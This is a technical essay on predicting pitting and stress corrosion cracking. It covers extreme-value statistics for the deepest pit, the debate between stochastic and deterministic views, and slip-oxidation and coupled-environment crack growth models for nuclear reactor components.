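Suppose a single hemispherical pit goes through a steel plate 1 mm thick with an area of 100 cm². The pit has a volume of about 0.002 cm³, which is equivalent to an average loss of 0.2 µm across the plate, or 1/5,000 of its thickness. If the pit took a year to grow, the average corrosion current was about 0.02 µA/cm². The same current spread evenly would take about 5,000 years to consume the plate.

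A badly pitted specimen may lose almost no weight. Kelly, Katona and Schindelholz (2019) therefore warn in *Pitting*, a handbook chapter on corrosion testing, that weighing a specimen before and after a test can be extremely misleading. In a power plant condenser, a hole in one tube lets cooling water into the steam circuit. According to *Statistical Analysis of Pitting Corrosion in Condenser Tubes* (1997), operators care mainly about the deepest attack in a unit. That depth depends on the one pit that started at the worst site and kept growing, but nobody has a map of the inclusions and scratches in a condenser where pits can start.

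### How much the pitting potential varies

If pits start at unmapped flaws, nominally identical specimens should pit at different potentials. Shibata and Takeyama (1977), in *Statistical Variation of Pitting Potential for Stainless Steels*, tested this by repeatedly measuring the pitting potential of two common stainless steels, types 304 and 316. They etched or polished each specimen in a standard way, placed it in oxygen-free 3.5 percent salt water at 35 °C and raised the potential by 20 mV a minute until it pitted. The pitting potentials followed a normal distribution, with what they call a fairly large standard deviation despite the careful control. Relative to the average, the spread was comparable to that in the fracture strength of solids.

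Shibata and Takeyama suggested applying the weakest-link model from the study of fracture, in which a specimen fails at its worst flaw. Under this model, the chance of pitting rises with area. If 10 percent of 1 cm² specimens pit at some potential, a 100 cm² plate behaves like 100 such specimens side by side. Its chance of not pitting is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. A potential that looks fairly safe in tests on small laboratory specimens may therefore be almost certain to cause pitting in larger plant equipment.

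The test method also affects the result. *Stochastic theory of pitting corrosion* describes an apparatus the same researchers built to test 12 specimens at once. At a constant potential, pits formed in three successive stages, each with its own rate, but the usual rising-potential test detected only the first. The measured pitting potential also increased with the square root of how fast they raised the potential.

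Later work confirms that the scatter is large. Frankel puts it on the order of hundreds of millivolts for most materials, which is more than the effect of a tenfold change in chloride. Kelly and colleagues show results for three versions of type 304 with different sulphur contents. The pitting potential varied widely within each version, even though the specimens of that version came from the same heat (one production batch) and went through identical tests.

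The repassivation potential, below which growing pits stop, is much more reproducible than the pitting potential. In the standard test on type 304 that Kelly and colleagues describe, it averages about 0.36 V below the pitting potential. They write that specialists now generally accept it as the better basis for design. Deeper pits can have lower repassivation potentials, though some data on stainless steels show a limiting value for pits 0.05 to 0.5 mm deep. A designer who keeps the metal below that limiting value doesn't need to know where pits will start, but may reject an alloy or an environment that would have caused no trouble.

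### Estimating the deepest pit from small samples

Many structures already have pits, and their owners want to know the depth of the worst one without inspecting every square centimetre. Extreme value statistics, which hydrologists use to estimate rare floods, offers a way to do this. An inspector measures the deepest pit on each of several small areas and fits a distribution to these maxima. The usual choice is the Gumbel distribution,

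F(x) = exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β))

where F(x) is the probability that the deepest pit on one sample area is shallower than x. The location μ is the most likely maximum depth, and the scale β measures the spread.

A structure T times as large as the sample area contains T such areas. If they are independent, the probability that none has a pit deeper than x is F(x) multiplied by itself T times. The result is another Gumbel distribution with the same scale, but its location has moved to

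x(max) = μ + β ln T

T is called the return period, a term from hydrology. Suppose that coupons of one size give a location of 0.50 mm and a scale of 0.08 mm. For a surface 1,000 times as large, the most likely depth of the deepest pit is 0.50 + 0.08 × 6.91, or about 1.05 mm.

A wall 1.05 mm thick would be a poor choice, however, because the deepest pit has a 63 percent chance of exceeding its most likely depth. The chance of perforation falls to about 15 percent with a 1.2 mm wall and about 0.4 percent with a 1.5 mm wall. These figures are sensitive to the scale β. If β were 0.10 mm instead of 0.08 mm, the chance of perforating the 1.2 mm wall would rise to 60 percent.

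*Application of Extreme Value Statistics to Corrosion* (Shibata, 1994) describes how the method came into use on Japanese oil tanks. After frequent leaks in the 1970s, the law required inspectors to measure the thickness of a tank's floor at the corners of every 10 cm square, which was slow and expensive. Araki and colleagues instead recorded the deepest pit in each of a random sample of 1 m² areas. For a 1,535 m² floor that had been in service for 12.6 years, the fitted distribution had a location of 1.41 mm and a scale of 0.694 mm. This gave an estimated maximum depth of 6.50 mm for the whole floor, more than four times the typical maximum in a 1 m² area.

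Shibata also gives a rule for sample size, under which about 30 samples are enough for a return period of 1,200, and 20 for 274. The rule assumes that β is 0.3 times μ and allows a standard error of a third of μ. For the tank floor, β was about half of μ, so the same number of samples would give a less certain estimate.

### When the extrapolation fails

The formula assumes that the small areas are independent, that they all come from one population, and that the chosen distribution still holds far beyond the deepest pit in the sample. Inspectors often find that the areas come from more than one population. Heat exchanger tubes corrode differently at the inlet and the outlet because the temperatures differ. In oil tanks, Imagawa found more deep pits along the welds than elsewhere. Coupons from the middle of a plate would underestimate the deepest pit on the weld, and a distribution fitted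 to the pooled data would describe neither place well. Shibata concludes that "statistics is less important than corrosion experience and knowledge", because someone has to sort the data by type of damage before fitting a distribution.

*A Bayesian block maxima over threshold approach applied to corrosion assessment* (Spearing and Hartog, 2025) describes a related problem at Shell. Inspectors usually record only the deepest pit in each heat exchanger tube. In a lightly corroded tube, even that pit may be shallow and of little use for predicting the extreme pits that cause leaks. Earlier methods treated every recorded maximum as extreme.

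The assumption about the tail is harder to check. The Gumbel distribution is the k = 0 case of a more general family, in which the shape parameter k controls how the largest values behave. If k is positive, pit depth has an upper limit, and if k is negative, very deep pits are more common than the Gumbel distribution predicts. Shibata reports that Laycock and colleagues found a positive k for stainless steels in acidified chloride solution. The table gives depths for the illustrative coupons at three values of k, with the same location and scale. The deepest pit has a 63 percent chance of exceeding each depth listed.

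| Shape k | Depth for 30 coupon areas (mm) | Depth for 1,000 coupon areas (mm) | Chance of perforating a 1.2 mm wall over 1,000 areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.90 | About 1 in a million |
| 0 (Gumbel) | 0.77 | 1.05 | 15 percent |
| −0.1 | 0.82 | 1.30 | 84 percent |

An inspector with 30 coupons could seldom tell these three cases apart, but they imply completely different depths for the deepest pit in the wall. Theory helps somewhat, since Shibata notes that pit depths usually follow a normal or exponential distribution, and the maxima of both approach the Gumbel form.

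The Gumbel formula can't extrapolate to a new environment, because it has no term for chloride, temperature or potential. Pit depths measured on coupons in one cooling water therefore don't reliably predict depths in another. Even a change of surface finish can matter. *Dependence of the Critical Pitting Temperature on surface roughness* reports tests on 904L, a highly alloyed stainless steel, in salt water. The lowest temperature at which stable pits could grow was 56 °C on a finely polished surface and 46 °C on a ground one. Testing in a harsher solution saves time but doesn't solve the problem. Kelly and colleagues write that there is currently no way to relate pitting rates in accelerated tests to those in other environments, so such tests can help to choose an alloy but can't predict its life.

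### Whether pitting is random

In *Probabilistic Evaluation of Localized Corrosion* (1978), Shibata calls the probabilistic nature of localised corrosion "intrinsic". In an award lecture, *Statistical and stochastic approaches to localized corrosion* (1996), he said that the large scatter in the laboratory and the field cannot be explained without statistics. He models pitting as a birth-and-death process, in which pits start and repassivate at random. In a simple version of such a model, pits start at a rate g, each has a constant chance r per unit time of repassivating, and a pit that reaches age τ becomes stable. Stable pits then appear at the rate g·exp(−rτ). Shibata reports that his model reproduces the observed distribution and accounts for the effects of surface area, alloying and flow on the pitting potential.

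Macdonald takes the opposite view, that pits obey the same laws as any other corrosion and the scatter comes from unmeasured differences between sites. He calls a model deterministic if natural laws such as the conservation of charge and mass constrain its output. Macdonald and Engelhardt's *A brief review of determinism in the prediction of localized corrosion damage* (2012) objects that most models of localised corrosion are empirical, so they fail outside the range of their calibration and "generally can only 'predict' what is already known".

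Scatter alone can't settle the dispute, because a fully deterministic process acting on unknown flaws would produce the same distribution of pitting potentials as a random one acting on identical sites. Nobody can repeat the test on the same site either, because the first pit destroys it. But there is good evidence that local conditions explain part of the scatter. Kelly and colleagues attribute it to how sensitive pit initiation is to the initial conditions. Eguchi (2022), in *Statistical Analysis of Nonmetallic Inclusions as Initiation Sites of Pitting Corrosion*, used an automated electron microscope to examine every inclusion on the surface of a stainless steel specimen, then looked at where pits formed. Larger inclusions were more likely to produce stable pits. Knowing an inclusion's size still gives only a probability of pitting, but a better-informed one than an average over the whole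 surface. Nobody knows whether a complete description of each site would remove the remaining uncertainty.

Newman takes a position between the two. He describes pitting as "empirically a stochastic process" with a critical potential that deserves a deterministic explanation. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, since theory has predicted the threshold well but individual pits poorly.

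On Shibata's view, an engineer should test many specimens, report a probability and avoid applying it to a different population. On Macdonald's view, the engineer should measure the constants of each process and then calculate what will happen, including in environments where nobody has yet seen a failure. But nobody can examine every inclusion in a power station, so the calculation still has to represent the sites by a distribution.

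### Damage functions

Macdonald and Engelhardt accept this and apply their deterministic models to a whole population of pits. EPRI's *Corrosion of Low Pressure Steam Turbine Components* (2000), which they wrote for the US Electric Power Research Institute, sets out the method for turbine blades. The damage function is a histogram of the number of pits or cracks per unit area at each depth, at a given time. To calculate it, a modeler needs the rate at which pits nucleate, the rate at which they grow and the probability that they survive. The component fails when the deepest pit or crack reaches a critical depth. For active pits of one type, the balance is

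∂f/∂t + ∂(Vf)/∂x = −γf

where f(x,t) is the number of active pits per unit area and depth, V is the growth rate and γ is the repassivation constant, the fraction of active pits that stop growing per unit time. New pits enter at zero depth. The modeler can change V, γ and the nucleation rate as the turbine starts up, runs and shuts down, which a Gumbel fit does not allow.

A simple case shows how the two methods are related. If every pit grows at a constant rate V and repassivates at a constant rate γ, the chance that it passes depth x is exp(−γx/V). The final depths are exponentially distributed, and the deepest of many follows a Gumbel distribution with a scale of V/γ. With V = 0.4 mm a year and γ = 5 a year, the scale is 0.08 mm, as in the coupon example. About 520 pits on each coupon would also give that example's location of 0.50 mm.

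Suppose that the water changes and γ falls by half. The scale doubles, and the most likely depth of the deepest pit over 1,000 coupon areas rises from 1.05 to 2.1 mm, given enough years to grow. A tenfold rise in the number of pits would add only 0.18 mm. In this simple case the prediction depends much more on how long pits survive than on how many start, so an error in a model of film breakdown may do less harm than an error in γ. (Real pits usually slow down as they deepen, which changes the numbers.)

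The damage function can therefore predict the effect of a new environment, but only if someone knows how γ, V and the nucleation rate depend on that environment. EPRI claims that deterministic models can predict damage without large databases for calibration. But its turbine model was a prototype that still lacked reliable electrochemical data, including the rates of the cathodic reactions and the corrosion current of the passive metal. The next step was to test it on real corrosion. Macdonald and Engelhardt later listed applications to oilfield equipment, turbines and heat exchangers.

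Other reviewers are more cautious about how complete such models are. Scully (2019), in *Future Frontiers in Corrosion Science and Engineering, Part II*, writes that no single quantitative model captures every stage from film breakdown to stable growth, and that rare events may determine a component's lifetime more than average properties do. Larrosa, Akid and Ainsworth (2018), in *Corrosion-fatigue*, found that the methods engineers use for the step from pit to crack under repeated loading rely heavily on fitted data and transfer poorly to other conditions.

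## Stress corrosion cracking and the attempts to calculate it from mechanism

A pit in a part under tension can turn into a crack. Predicting how the crack develops requires combining the chemistry of the pit with the mechanics of the load and the structure of the metal. Much of the research on stress corrosion cracking (SCC) comes from nuclear power, where two cases recur. Type 304 stainless steel cracks in boiling water reactors (BWRs), where the water is at about 288 °C and contains some oxygen. Alloy 600, a nickel alloy with chromium and iron, cracks in pressurised water reactors (PWRs), where the water contains dissolved hydrogen and almost no oxygen.

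Two groups have tried to calculate the growth rate of these cracks from the processes that drive them. One was F. P. Ford and Peter Andresen at General Electric, and the other was Digby Macdonald and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University and later at Berkeley. Both groups presented their models as predictions from fundamental science, but both models need some calibration.

### What happens at a crack tip

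Ford and Andresen, in *Modelling of environmentally assisted cracking*, describe a repeating cycle in which the load deforms the metal at the tip of a crack and breaks the brittle oxide film on it. Water reaches the bare metal, which oxidises rapidly until a new film covers it. Even under a constant load, metal creeps (stretches slowly), so the new film eventually breaks too. Each cycle moves the tip forward a little. The sides of the crack strain much less and keep their film, so the crack stays sharp. If the tip advances no faster than the sides corrode, the crack becomes blunt and stops.

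The solution inside the crack also becomes different from the water outside, much as it does in a pit, and negative ions build up at the tip. William Shack of Argonne National Laboratory reviewed General Electric's work for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). His *Technical Letter Report on The General Electric PLEDGE Code* (2000) cites models and experiments in which the sulphate concentration at the tip is 100 to 200 times that of the water outside. Reactor water with 5 parts per billion of sulphate could therefore produce 0.5 to 1 part per million at a crack tip.

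The crack's path depends on the metal's structure. Metals consist of small crystals called grains. In type 304, the heat of welding can make chromium carbides form along the boundaries between grains, which leaves the metal beside the boundaries short of chromium, with a less protective film. Cracks in such steel, which metallurgists call sensitised, usually follow the boundaries (intergranular cracking), while cracks in other steel may cut across the grains (transgranular cracking).

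### The rival mechanisms

Ford and Andresen's cycle is called the slip-oxidation mechanism, after the slip of atomic planes that deforms the metal. The best evidence comes from sensitised type 304 in oxygenated water. NRC's *Materials Degradation Modes and their Prediction* shows crack growth rates measured under constant, steadily rising and cyclic loads. All three sets follow the same line when plotted against the strain rate at the crack tip. This makes sense if each kind of load drives the crack by breaking the film. But as Ford notes in *Quantitative Prediction of Environmentally Assisted Cracking*, the strain rates are calculated, so the plot tests the strain calculation and the mechanism together.

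Hydrogen embrittlement is the main alternative. The reactions in a crack can produce hydrogen atoms, which are small enough to enter the metal. Díaz (2021) describes how they gather in the stretched region ahead of the tip and weaken the bonds between metal atoms there. This could explain why Alloy 600 cracks in water with almost no oxygen and in pure steam containing hydrogen. Carbides on the grain boundaries make stainless steel more likely to crack in a BWR but make Alloy 600 more resistant in a PWR, so an explanation for one alloy doesn't simply carry over to the other. According to the NRC, intensive research has not produced general agreement on the mechanism in Alloy 600.

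An older NRC review found that hydrogen could qualitatively explain a wider range of effects than dissolution at the crack tip could, but that almost nobody had quantified the hydrogen mechanism. Dissolution models made quantitative predictions, but they tended to overpredict crack growth in many conditions.

In internal oxidation, water penetrates the grain boundaries and reacts with chromium inside the metal, and the oxide wedges the boundaries open. *Development and Integration of Light Water Reactor (LWR) Materials Corrosion Degradation Codes* (Macdonald, Yang and colleagues, 2019) surveys the literature and concludes that this mechanism has the most experimental support as an explanation of cracking in PWRs. It then uses the mechanism to build a model of crack initiation, and reports that the model reproduces the effects of stress, temperature, cold work (deformation during manufacture)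 and water chemistry.

However, the same team used other mechanisms to model how cracks grow in Alloy 600. They adapted their model of cracking in stainless steel, and they also developed one in which hydrogen gas builds up pressure in tiny voids on the grain boundaries. They report that both growth models agree excellently with experiment. Cracks could start by one mechanism and grow by another, but if two growth models both fit the data well, the fit can't show which growth mechanism is right.

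In film-induced cleavage, which Sieradzki and Newman proposed in 1985, a crack in a brittle surface film gathers enough speed to continue into the ductile metal underneath before it stops, so each rupture advances the crack further than dissolution alone would. Macdonald (2023), in *The Role of Determinism in the Prediction of Corrosion Damage*, describes oscillations in the electric current from cracks in sensitised steel and attributes them to tiny fractures at the crack tip. Such fractures would fit film-induced cleavage, but repeated film rupture followed by dissolution would also make the current fluctuate. The oscillations are therefore better evidence that cracks advance in steps than of what causes each step.

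The choice of mechanism matters most when conditions change. Lowering the corrosion potential should slow a crack that grows by oxidation, but it can also favour the reaction that produces hydrogen. Two models that give the same result at one potential may therefore predict different effects from changing it.

### How stress, chemistry and microstructure interact

*Proposed Crack Growth Rate Disposition Curves For Stress Corrosion Cracking* (Andresen, Carter and Kumagai, 2022) attributes SCC to complex interactions among about 10 primary variables and hundreds of secondary ones, grouped under stress, environment and microstructure. Testing every combination of 10 variables at only three levels each would take 59,049 experiments, not counting repeat tests or secondary variables.

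The variables interact, so researchers need far more tests than they would if each had a separate effect. More oxygen in the water raises the corrosion potential of the outer surface. This increases the voltage difference between the mouth of the crack and its tip, which draws in more sulphate and chloride. These ions slow the repair of the film, so each rupture exposes the metal for longer. A shortage of chromium at the grain boundary also slows the repair. Higher stress breaks the film more often, leaving it less time to re-form between breaks. The same rise in oxygen may therefore do little harm to sound steel under a low load but a great deal to a sensitised weld under a high one.

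Some of these variables are also hard to pin down. The NRC lists factors that experimenters and plant operators often don't define or control well, including how the load is applied, the shape and distribution of sulphide inclusions, the flow of water past the crack mouth and the water's conductivity. Even heats of Alloy 600 with similar compositions and processing histories can differ greatly in how easily they crack.

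A mechanistic model is attractive here because it could replace most of the missing experiments. If all these variables affect growth only by changing how often the film breaks and how quickly it heals, a modeler needs to know only those two things.

### Deriving the slip-oxidation growth rate

Suppose the oxide film breaks each time the metal beneath it stretches by the fracture strain ε(f). If the metal at the crack tip strains at a rate ε̇, the time between ruptures is t(f) = ε(f)/ε̇. With an illustrative fracture strain of 0.001 and a strain rate of 10⁻⁸ per second, the film breaks about once every 28 hours.

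At each rupture the current density jumps to its bare-metal value i₀. After a short time t₀, it decays as the film re-forms:

i = i₀(t/t₀)⁻ⁿ

The exponent n, between 0 and 1, measures how quickly the film heals. A low n means slow repair. Adding up the current over one cycle gives the charge per unit area, apart from a small correction for the first moments:

Q = i₀ t₀ⁿ t(f)¹⁻ⁿ / (1 − n)

By Faraday's law, this charge oxidises a thickness MQ/(zFρ) of metal, with M, z and ρ defined as before. Dividing by the time between ruptures and replacing t(f) with ε(f)/ε̇ gives the average growth rate:

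V = [M/(zFρ)] × [i₀ t₀ⁿ / ((1 − n) ε(f)ⁿ)] × ε̇ⁿ

Everything in front of ε̇ⁿ depends on the metal and the solution, so the equation shortens to

V = A ε̇ⁿ

The equation applies only over a limited range of strain rates. Above about 0.01 per second, the metal stays bare, and the crack cannot grow faster than bare metal dissolves. At very low strain rates, the crack becomes blunt.

To find A and n, Ford and Andresen measured how the current decays on thin wires. They made the wires from alloys that represent the metal at the crack tip, with less chromium for sensitised steel, and placed them in solutions that represent the water there. They removed the film by applying a low potential, then switched quickly to the potential of interest and recorded the current as a new film formed.

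The NRC gives the resulting constant as A = 7.8 × 10⁻³ × n^3.6, with V in centimetres per second. At n = 0.54 this is 8.5 × 10⁻⁴, which matches the coefficient of the line Ford and Andresen drew through data for sensitised type 304 in water with 8 parts per million of oxygen. Two other lines in Shack's report, for n = 0.39 and n = 0.47, also match the formula closely. The exponent of 3.6 does not follow from the derivation, so it appears to come from measurements. It lets the formula represent all the effects of the metal and the water with a single number, n.

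The table shows how much depends on that number.

| n | A | Growth at 10⁻⁸ per second (mm a year) | Growth at 10⁻⁷ per second (mm a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 20 | 64 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 6.2 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.7 | 8.6 |
| 0.8 | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 0.44 | 2.8 |

At a strain rate of 10⁻⁸ per second, raising n from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the growth rate about twelvefold. At 10⁻⁷ per second the reduction is only about sevenfold, and the formula gives no difference near 2 × 10⁻³ per second, where the film breaks so often that its speed of repair hardly matters. The model is therefore most sensitive to n when the metal strains slowly, as it does in a part under constant load.

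Shack found a possible inconsistency in how the model sets n. In the wire data he had, adding sulphate made the current decay more steeply, which implies a higher n and a slower crack. But sulphate also raises the water's conductivity, and in General Electric's published curves n falls as conductivity rises, which implies a faster crack. He called the two "somewhat contradictory", though he had access to only a small part of the data.

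### The strain rate at the crack tip

The wire tests measure film repair separately from crack growth, so that part of the model is mechanistic by the definitions used here. The strain rate is harder to justify. Under constant load, it is proportional to K⁴ in the published relation and equals 10⁻⁸ per second at a K of about 22 MPa√m. Doubling K multiplies the strain rate by 16, and so the growth rate by 4 if n is 0.5 and by about 7 if n is 0.7. Shack reports that the constants in this relation were calibrated purely empirically, although Ford and Andresen described their prediction equations as "in no way empirical in nature".

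Díaz reviews two further criticisms. In 2007 Gutman argued that brittle oxides usually break at strains below the metal's elastic limit, so the film could break before the metal deforms permanently. In 2009 M. M. Hall argued that the strain rate depends on the position of the tip as well as on time. A given point in the metal strains more as the crack approaches it, so a faster crack produces a higher strain rate. This can be written as

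ε̇ = s + gV

where s is the strain rate if the crack stood still, and g is how steeply the strain rises towards the tip. The growth rate V now appears on both sides of the calculation. If the crack's own movement causes most of the strain, s is negligible and the solution is

V = (A gⁿ)^(1/(1−n))

An error in A has a much larger effect in this limit. Doubling A doubles the growth rate in the original equation, but here it multiplies the rate by 4 if n is 0.5 and by 10 if n is 0.7. Real cracks probably lie between the two cases. Macdonald and colleagues have since adopted Hall's equation in their model.

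### Comparisons with measured crack growth

Ford and Andresen compared their predictions with 274 measurements on type 304 over a wide range of conditions. On average, the calculated growth rate was 1.17 times the observed one. They attributed the scatter to uncertainty about the exact conditions of each test.

Shack was less convinced by such comparisons. General Electric usually published them as graphs without tables, so outsiders could not check the test conditions. One frequently reprinted graph had 340 data points. He estimated that about 300 of them came from cyclic tests so severe that the cracks would have grown at similar rates in air, which means those points provide little evidence about SCC.

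He therefore ran his own comparison with PLEDGE, General Electric's computer code based on the model. The table gives the average ratio of predicted to measured growth. The second column covers only tests in water with a conductivity of 0.2 µS/cm or less, which is closest to the water in modern BWRs.

| Data set | Ratio, all tests | Ratio, low-conductivity tests |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied by Andresen, intergranular | 1.6 | 1.0 |
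| Argonne, intergranular | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Industry database after screening, intergranular | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Argonne, transgranular | 0.7 | 0.3 |

PLEDGE predicted the average of Andresen's low-conductivity data almost perfectly. It was too high by a factor of about three on the other intergranular sets, and too low by a similar factor on transgranular cracks. The industry figures also make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is. Before screening, the ratio for all tests was 8.3. The screening removed growth rates that looked unreasonably low for their conditions, but none that looked too high, because more of the things that can go wrong in a test slow a crack than speed it up. But removing low values also brings the data closer to a model that predicts high ones.

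The result also depends on a judgement about how sensitised the steel was. PLEDGE represents this with a value from an electrochemical test called EPR, and varying it from 0 to 30 C/cm² changes the predicted growth rate by a factor of about 50. Argonne had measured an EPR of 2 on some specimens, but Shack used 15 because he thought their heat treatment had removed more chromium from the grain boundaries than the test indicated. With the measured value, the average ratio for the set falls from 5.2 to 1.0. He calls EPR a "potent 'adjustable' parameter" because an analyst who knew the growth rate could choose a value to match it.

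The data were also poor. When the Swedish nuclear regulator organised a comparison between laboratories, the crack growth rates they measured under supposedly identical, tightly controlled conditions differed by up to three orders of magnitude, so a model could hardly match all of them.

Shack concluded that PLEDGE gives safe, moderately high predictions for welds if the analyst sets EPR to 15. This supports using the model as an upper bound, which is what a safety case needs, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can calculate the growth rate of a particular crack.

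### The coupled environment fracture model

In the Ford-Andresen equation, the water outside the crack matters only through its effect on A and n. Macdonald and colleagues added an explicit condition linking the crack to the outer surface. Most of the current from the dissolving metal at the tip flows out of the crack through the water to the outer surface, where oxygen or another oxidant takes up the electrons. In *An advanced coupled environment fracture model for predicting crack growth rate*, the main condition a growing crack has to satisfy is conservation of charge, which means that the current leaving the crack must equal the net current consumed on the outer surface.

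In outline, the calculation for a crack in a reactor starts with the water, which radiation splits into hydrogen, oxygen and hydrogen peroxide. The modeler calculates how much of each is present at that place in the reactor, then uses mixed-potential theory to calculate the corrosion potential of the outer surface. Next, the modeler guesses the potential at the crack mouth, calculates the current the crack would send out and the current the outer surface would consume, and adjusts the guess until the two are equal. Finally, Faraday's law converts the current at the crack tip into a growth rate. *Theoretical estimation of crack growth rates in type 304 stainless steel* also includes the growth of voids in the metal, which lets a crack grow mechanically at very low potentials.

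The model predicts that conditions either inside or outside the crack can limit its growth. Faster flow can speed up a crack by bringing more oxygen to the outer surface, but it can also flush the aggressive solution out of a short, open crack. In an experiment that Macdonald describes, coating the outer surface with an insulator greatly reduced both the current and the growth of the crack. This is good evidence that the outer surface matters, but it doesn't clearly favour his model over Ford and Andresen's, because a coating that blocks the oxygen reaction would probably also weaken the voltage difference that draws sulphate into the crack. Macdonald adds that the growth rate is proportional to the current, but he cites unpublished data for this.

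The most useful prediction is that a crack grows more slowly as it deepens, because the current has to travel further through poorly conducting water, which leaves less voltage to drive the reaction at the tip. In *Determinism in Science and Engineering*, Macdonald (2021) predicts that a crack in the core shroud, a steel cylinder around the fuel in a BWR, will grow by 2.2 cm in ten years of normal operation. Adding hydrogen to the water, which lowers the corrosion potential, reduces the predicted growth to 0.6 cm if the operator does it from the start, or 1.9 cm if the operator waits five years.

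At constant growth rates, the delayed treatment would result in 1.4 cm of growth, from five years at 0.22 cm a year and five at 0.06 cm a year. The model predicts 1.9 cm because most of the growth happens while the crack is still short. In practice, this means that waiting loses most of the benefit. Macdonald writes that experiments have since confirmed that cracks slow down as they grow. In a particular component, though, K may rise as the crack deepens and work against this effect.

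### Inputs and calibration

Conservation of charge requires the currents to balance, but it does not determine how fast each reaction runs. Macdonald and colleagues studied how their reactor code responds to 79 inputs, including reaction rates, radiation yields (the amounts of each chemical that radiation produces) and the constants for reactions on steel. The results depended most on the radiation yields and on the exchange currents, Tafel constants and standard potentials. With newer radiation yields, the calculated oxygen level and corrosion potential came much closer to measurements at the Leibstadt reactor in Switzerland.

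Other tests showed how uncertain the chemistry is. The team tried two alternative published sets of reaction rates for irradiated water and found that their usual set agreed better with plant data. One of the alternatives gave hydrogen peroxide levels similar to those from the usual set if they made the peroxide break down 100 times faster. They also removed reactions that had seemed to have little effect on the corrosion potential, and the calculated potential changed by up to about 100 mV in one part of the reactor and by about 25 mV in others. Crack growth rises roughly exponentially with potential over part of the range, so an error of 100 mV could change the predicted growth considerably.

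The model also has to be calibrated against crack growth measurements. Vankeerberghen and Macdonald, in *Predicting crack growth rate vs. temperature behaviour of type 304 stainless steel*, calibrated it at a single temperature and then compared its predictions with measured growth over a considerable range of temperatures. This is a better test than refitting the model at every temperature, which could hide errors in how predicted growth changes with temperature. However, the overall level of the prediction still depends on the calibration, so it is semi-empirical by the definitions used here.

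Variation in the inputs also limits how accurate the result can be. The team found that if the inputs follow normal distributions, the predicted growth rate follows a log-normal one with a long tail of fast cracks, as measured growth rates do, because growth depends exponentially on some inputs. For illustration, if a 100 mV change in potential changed the growth rate tenfold, an uncertainty of ±50 mV would make the predicted rate uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction. Macdonald and colleagues regard this variation in inputs as the ultimate limit on how accurately anyone can calculate crack growth in practice.

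### Whether only deterministic models extrapolate safely

Macdonald argues that engineers have to use deterministic models because they will never have enough data for reliable empirical ones. *Deterministic Prediction of Localized Corrosion Damage in Power Plant Coolant Circuits* (Macdonald and Engelhardt, 2000) points out that failures are rare and that plants of the same design soon become unique as their operating histories diverge. An empirical model would need data on many failures under comparable conditions, which no single plant can supply. The introduction to *Mechanism and Predictive/Deterministic Aspects of Corrosion*, the special issue that contains Macdonald's 2023 article, claims that empirical models can usually predict ahead by up to about 10 times the period their data cover, while deterministic models can predict ahead by 1,000 times that period or more.

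He also sets strict rules for a deterministic model. It needs at least as many independent equations as unknowns, the modeler may not add relations just to make it work, and nobody should test it on its calibration data. He accepts that every model eventually fails and that one clear disagreement with observation refutes it.

This is a strong argument against extrapolating empirical fits, but a weaker one for trusting deterministic predictions. Conservation laws exclude some results but still allow a wide range. The earlier calculations for iron in acid all conserved charge, yet their results differed widely. A deterministic model extrapolates safely only if its constants remain correct and the same mechanism stays in control. Specialists don't agree on what that mechanism is for Alloy 600. Under Macdonald's procedure, the modeler also adjusts the model when it disagrees with experiment,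 and rejects it only when no valid adjustment works. A model with dozens of uncertain inputs could be adjusted many times before it was rejected.

The journal published a disagreement between Macdonald and one of his anonymous reviewers about crack initiation, the period before a growing crack exists. The reviewer suggested that the "inherent nature" of initiation might make statistics the better approach, and proposed a Weibull distribution (often used for times to failure) whose parameters change with temperature according to the Arrhenius equation. Macdonald replied that cracks, like pits, form by a deterministic process, and that the scatter reflects variation in the underlying quantities and measurement error. He cited the point defect model, which predicts the distributions of both waiting times and breakdown voltages. He wrote that adding an Arrhenius term would just introduce two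 more unknowns, and that stopping at a statistical description seemed "somewhat pointless".

Macdonald was more moderate when the reviewer asked whether a deterministic approach should always come first. He said it should if there are too few data for an empirical model, and added that even hundreds or thousands of crack growth measurements leave large gaps because many experimenters did not record important variables. The reviewer thought that PWR researchers might have ignored electrochemistry because the plants' water chemistry is stable. Macdonald disagreed and blamed the lack of electrochemistry in mechanical and nuclear engineering degrees.

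As with pits, predicting crack initiation still requires a distribution to represent the unmeasured differences between sites. In their 2019 report, Macdonald's team described measured initiation times as seemingly random and widely scattered, and called predicting them the "greatest theoretical problem in corrosion science". Their proposed theory starts by assuming that local surface stress is normally distributed across initiation sites. Applying it to a real component would require estimating the mean and spread of that distribution, much as the reviewer's approach would require estimating the parameters of a Weibull distribution.

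## Crack growth equations used in nuclear plants and the decisions that rest on them

In October 2000, during a refuelling shutdown at the VC Summer nuclear plant in South Carolina, workers traced crystals of boric acid to a small hole in a weld between the reactor vessel and a main coolant pipe. A stress corrosion crack had grown through the weld. The same year, inspectors at Ringhals 3, a Swedish reactor, found two cracks partway through a similar weld. The owner of a cracked weld has to decide whether to repair it now or run the reactor until a later shutdown. The owner needs a crack growth rate to make that decision, and has to make it before specialists agree on how nickel alloys crack.

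Plants take the crack growth rate from a disposition curve, an agreed equation for deciding how long a component with a detected flaw may stay in service. EPRI published one for Alloy 600 in its 2002 report MRP-55. EPRI's *Materials Reliability Program* (2004) (MRP-115) added curves for the weld metals used with Alloy 600 (Alloys 82, 182 and 132). The American Society of Mechanical Engineers later wrote these equations into its code for evaluating flaws in operating plants. EPRI's *Materials Reliability Program* (2018) (MRP-420) revised them with two to four times as much data, but they remain semi-empirical.

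### From laboratory tests to an equation

To measure a growth rate, a laboratory starts a crack in a notched block of metal by loading it repeatedly (fatigue), then holds the block under load in hot water similar to a reactor's. Fatigue cracks cut across the metal's grains, but stress corrosion cracks in these welds run between them. The crack may therefore advance far along weak grain boundaries and not move at all elsewhere.

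EPRI assembled an international panel to decide which tests to trust. Its members couldn't agree on why parts of a crack front had not grown. The fatigue crack might have failed to switch to growing along the grain boundaries there, which would be an artefact of the test, or the metal there might have resisted cracking better, which would be a real property of the weld. The panel agreed that counting these parts as zero growth would make the rate look too low, so it averaged over only the parts that had grown.

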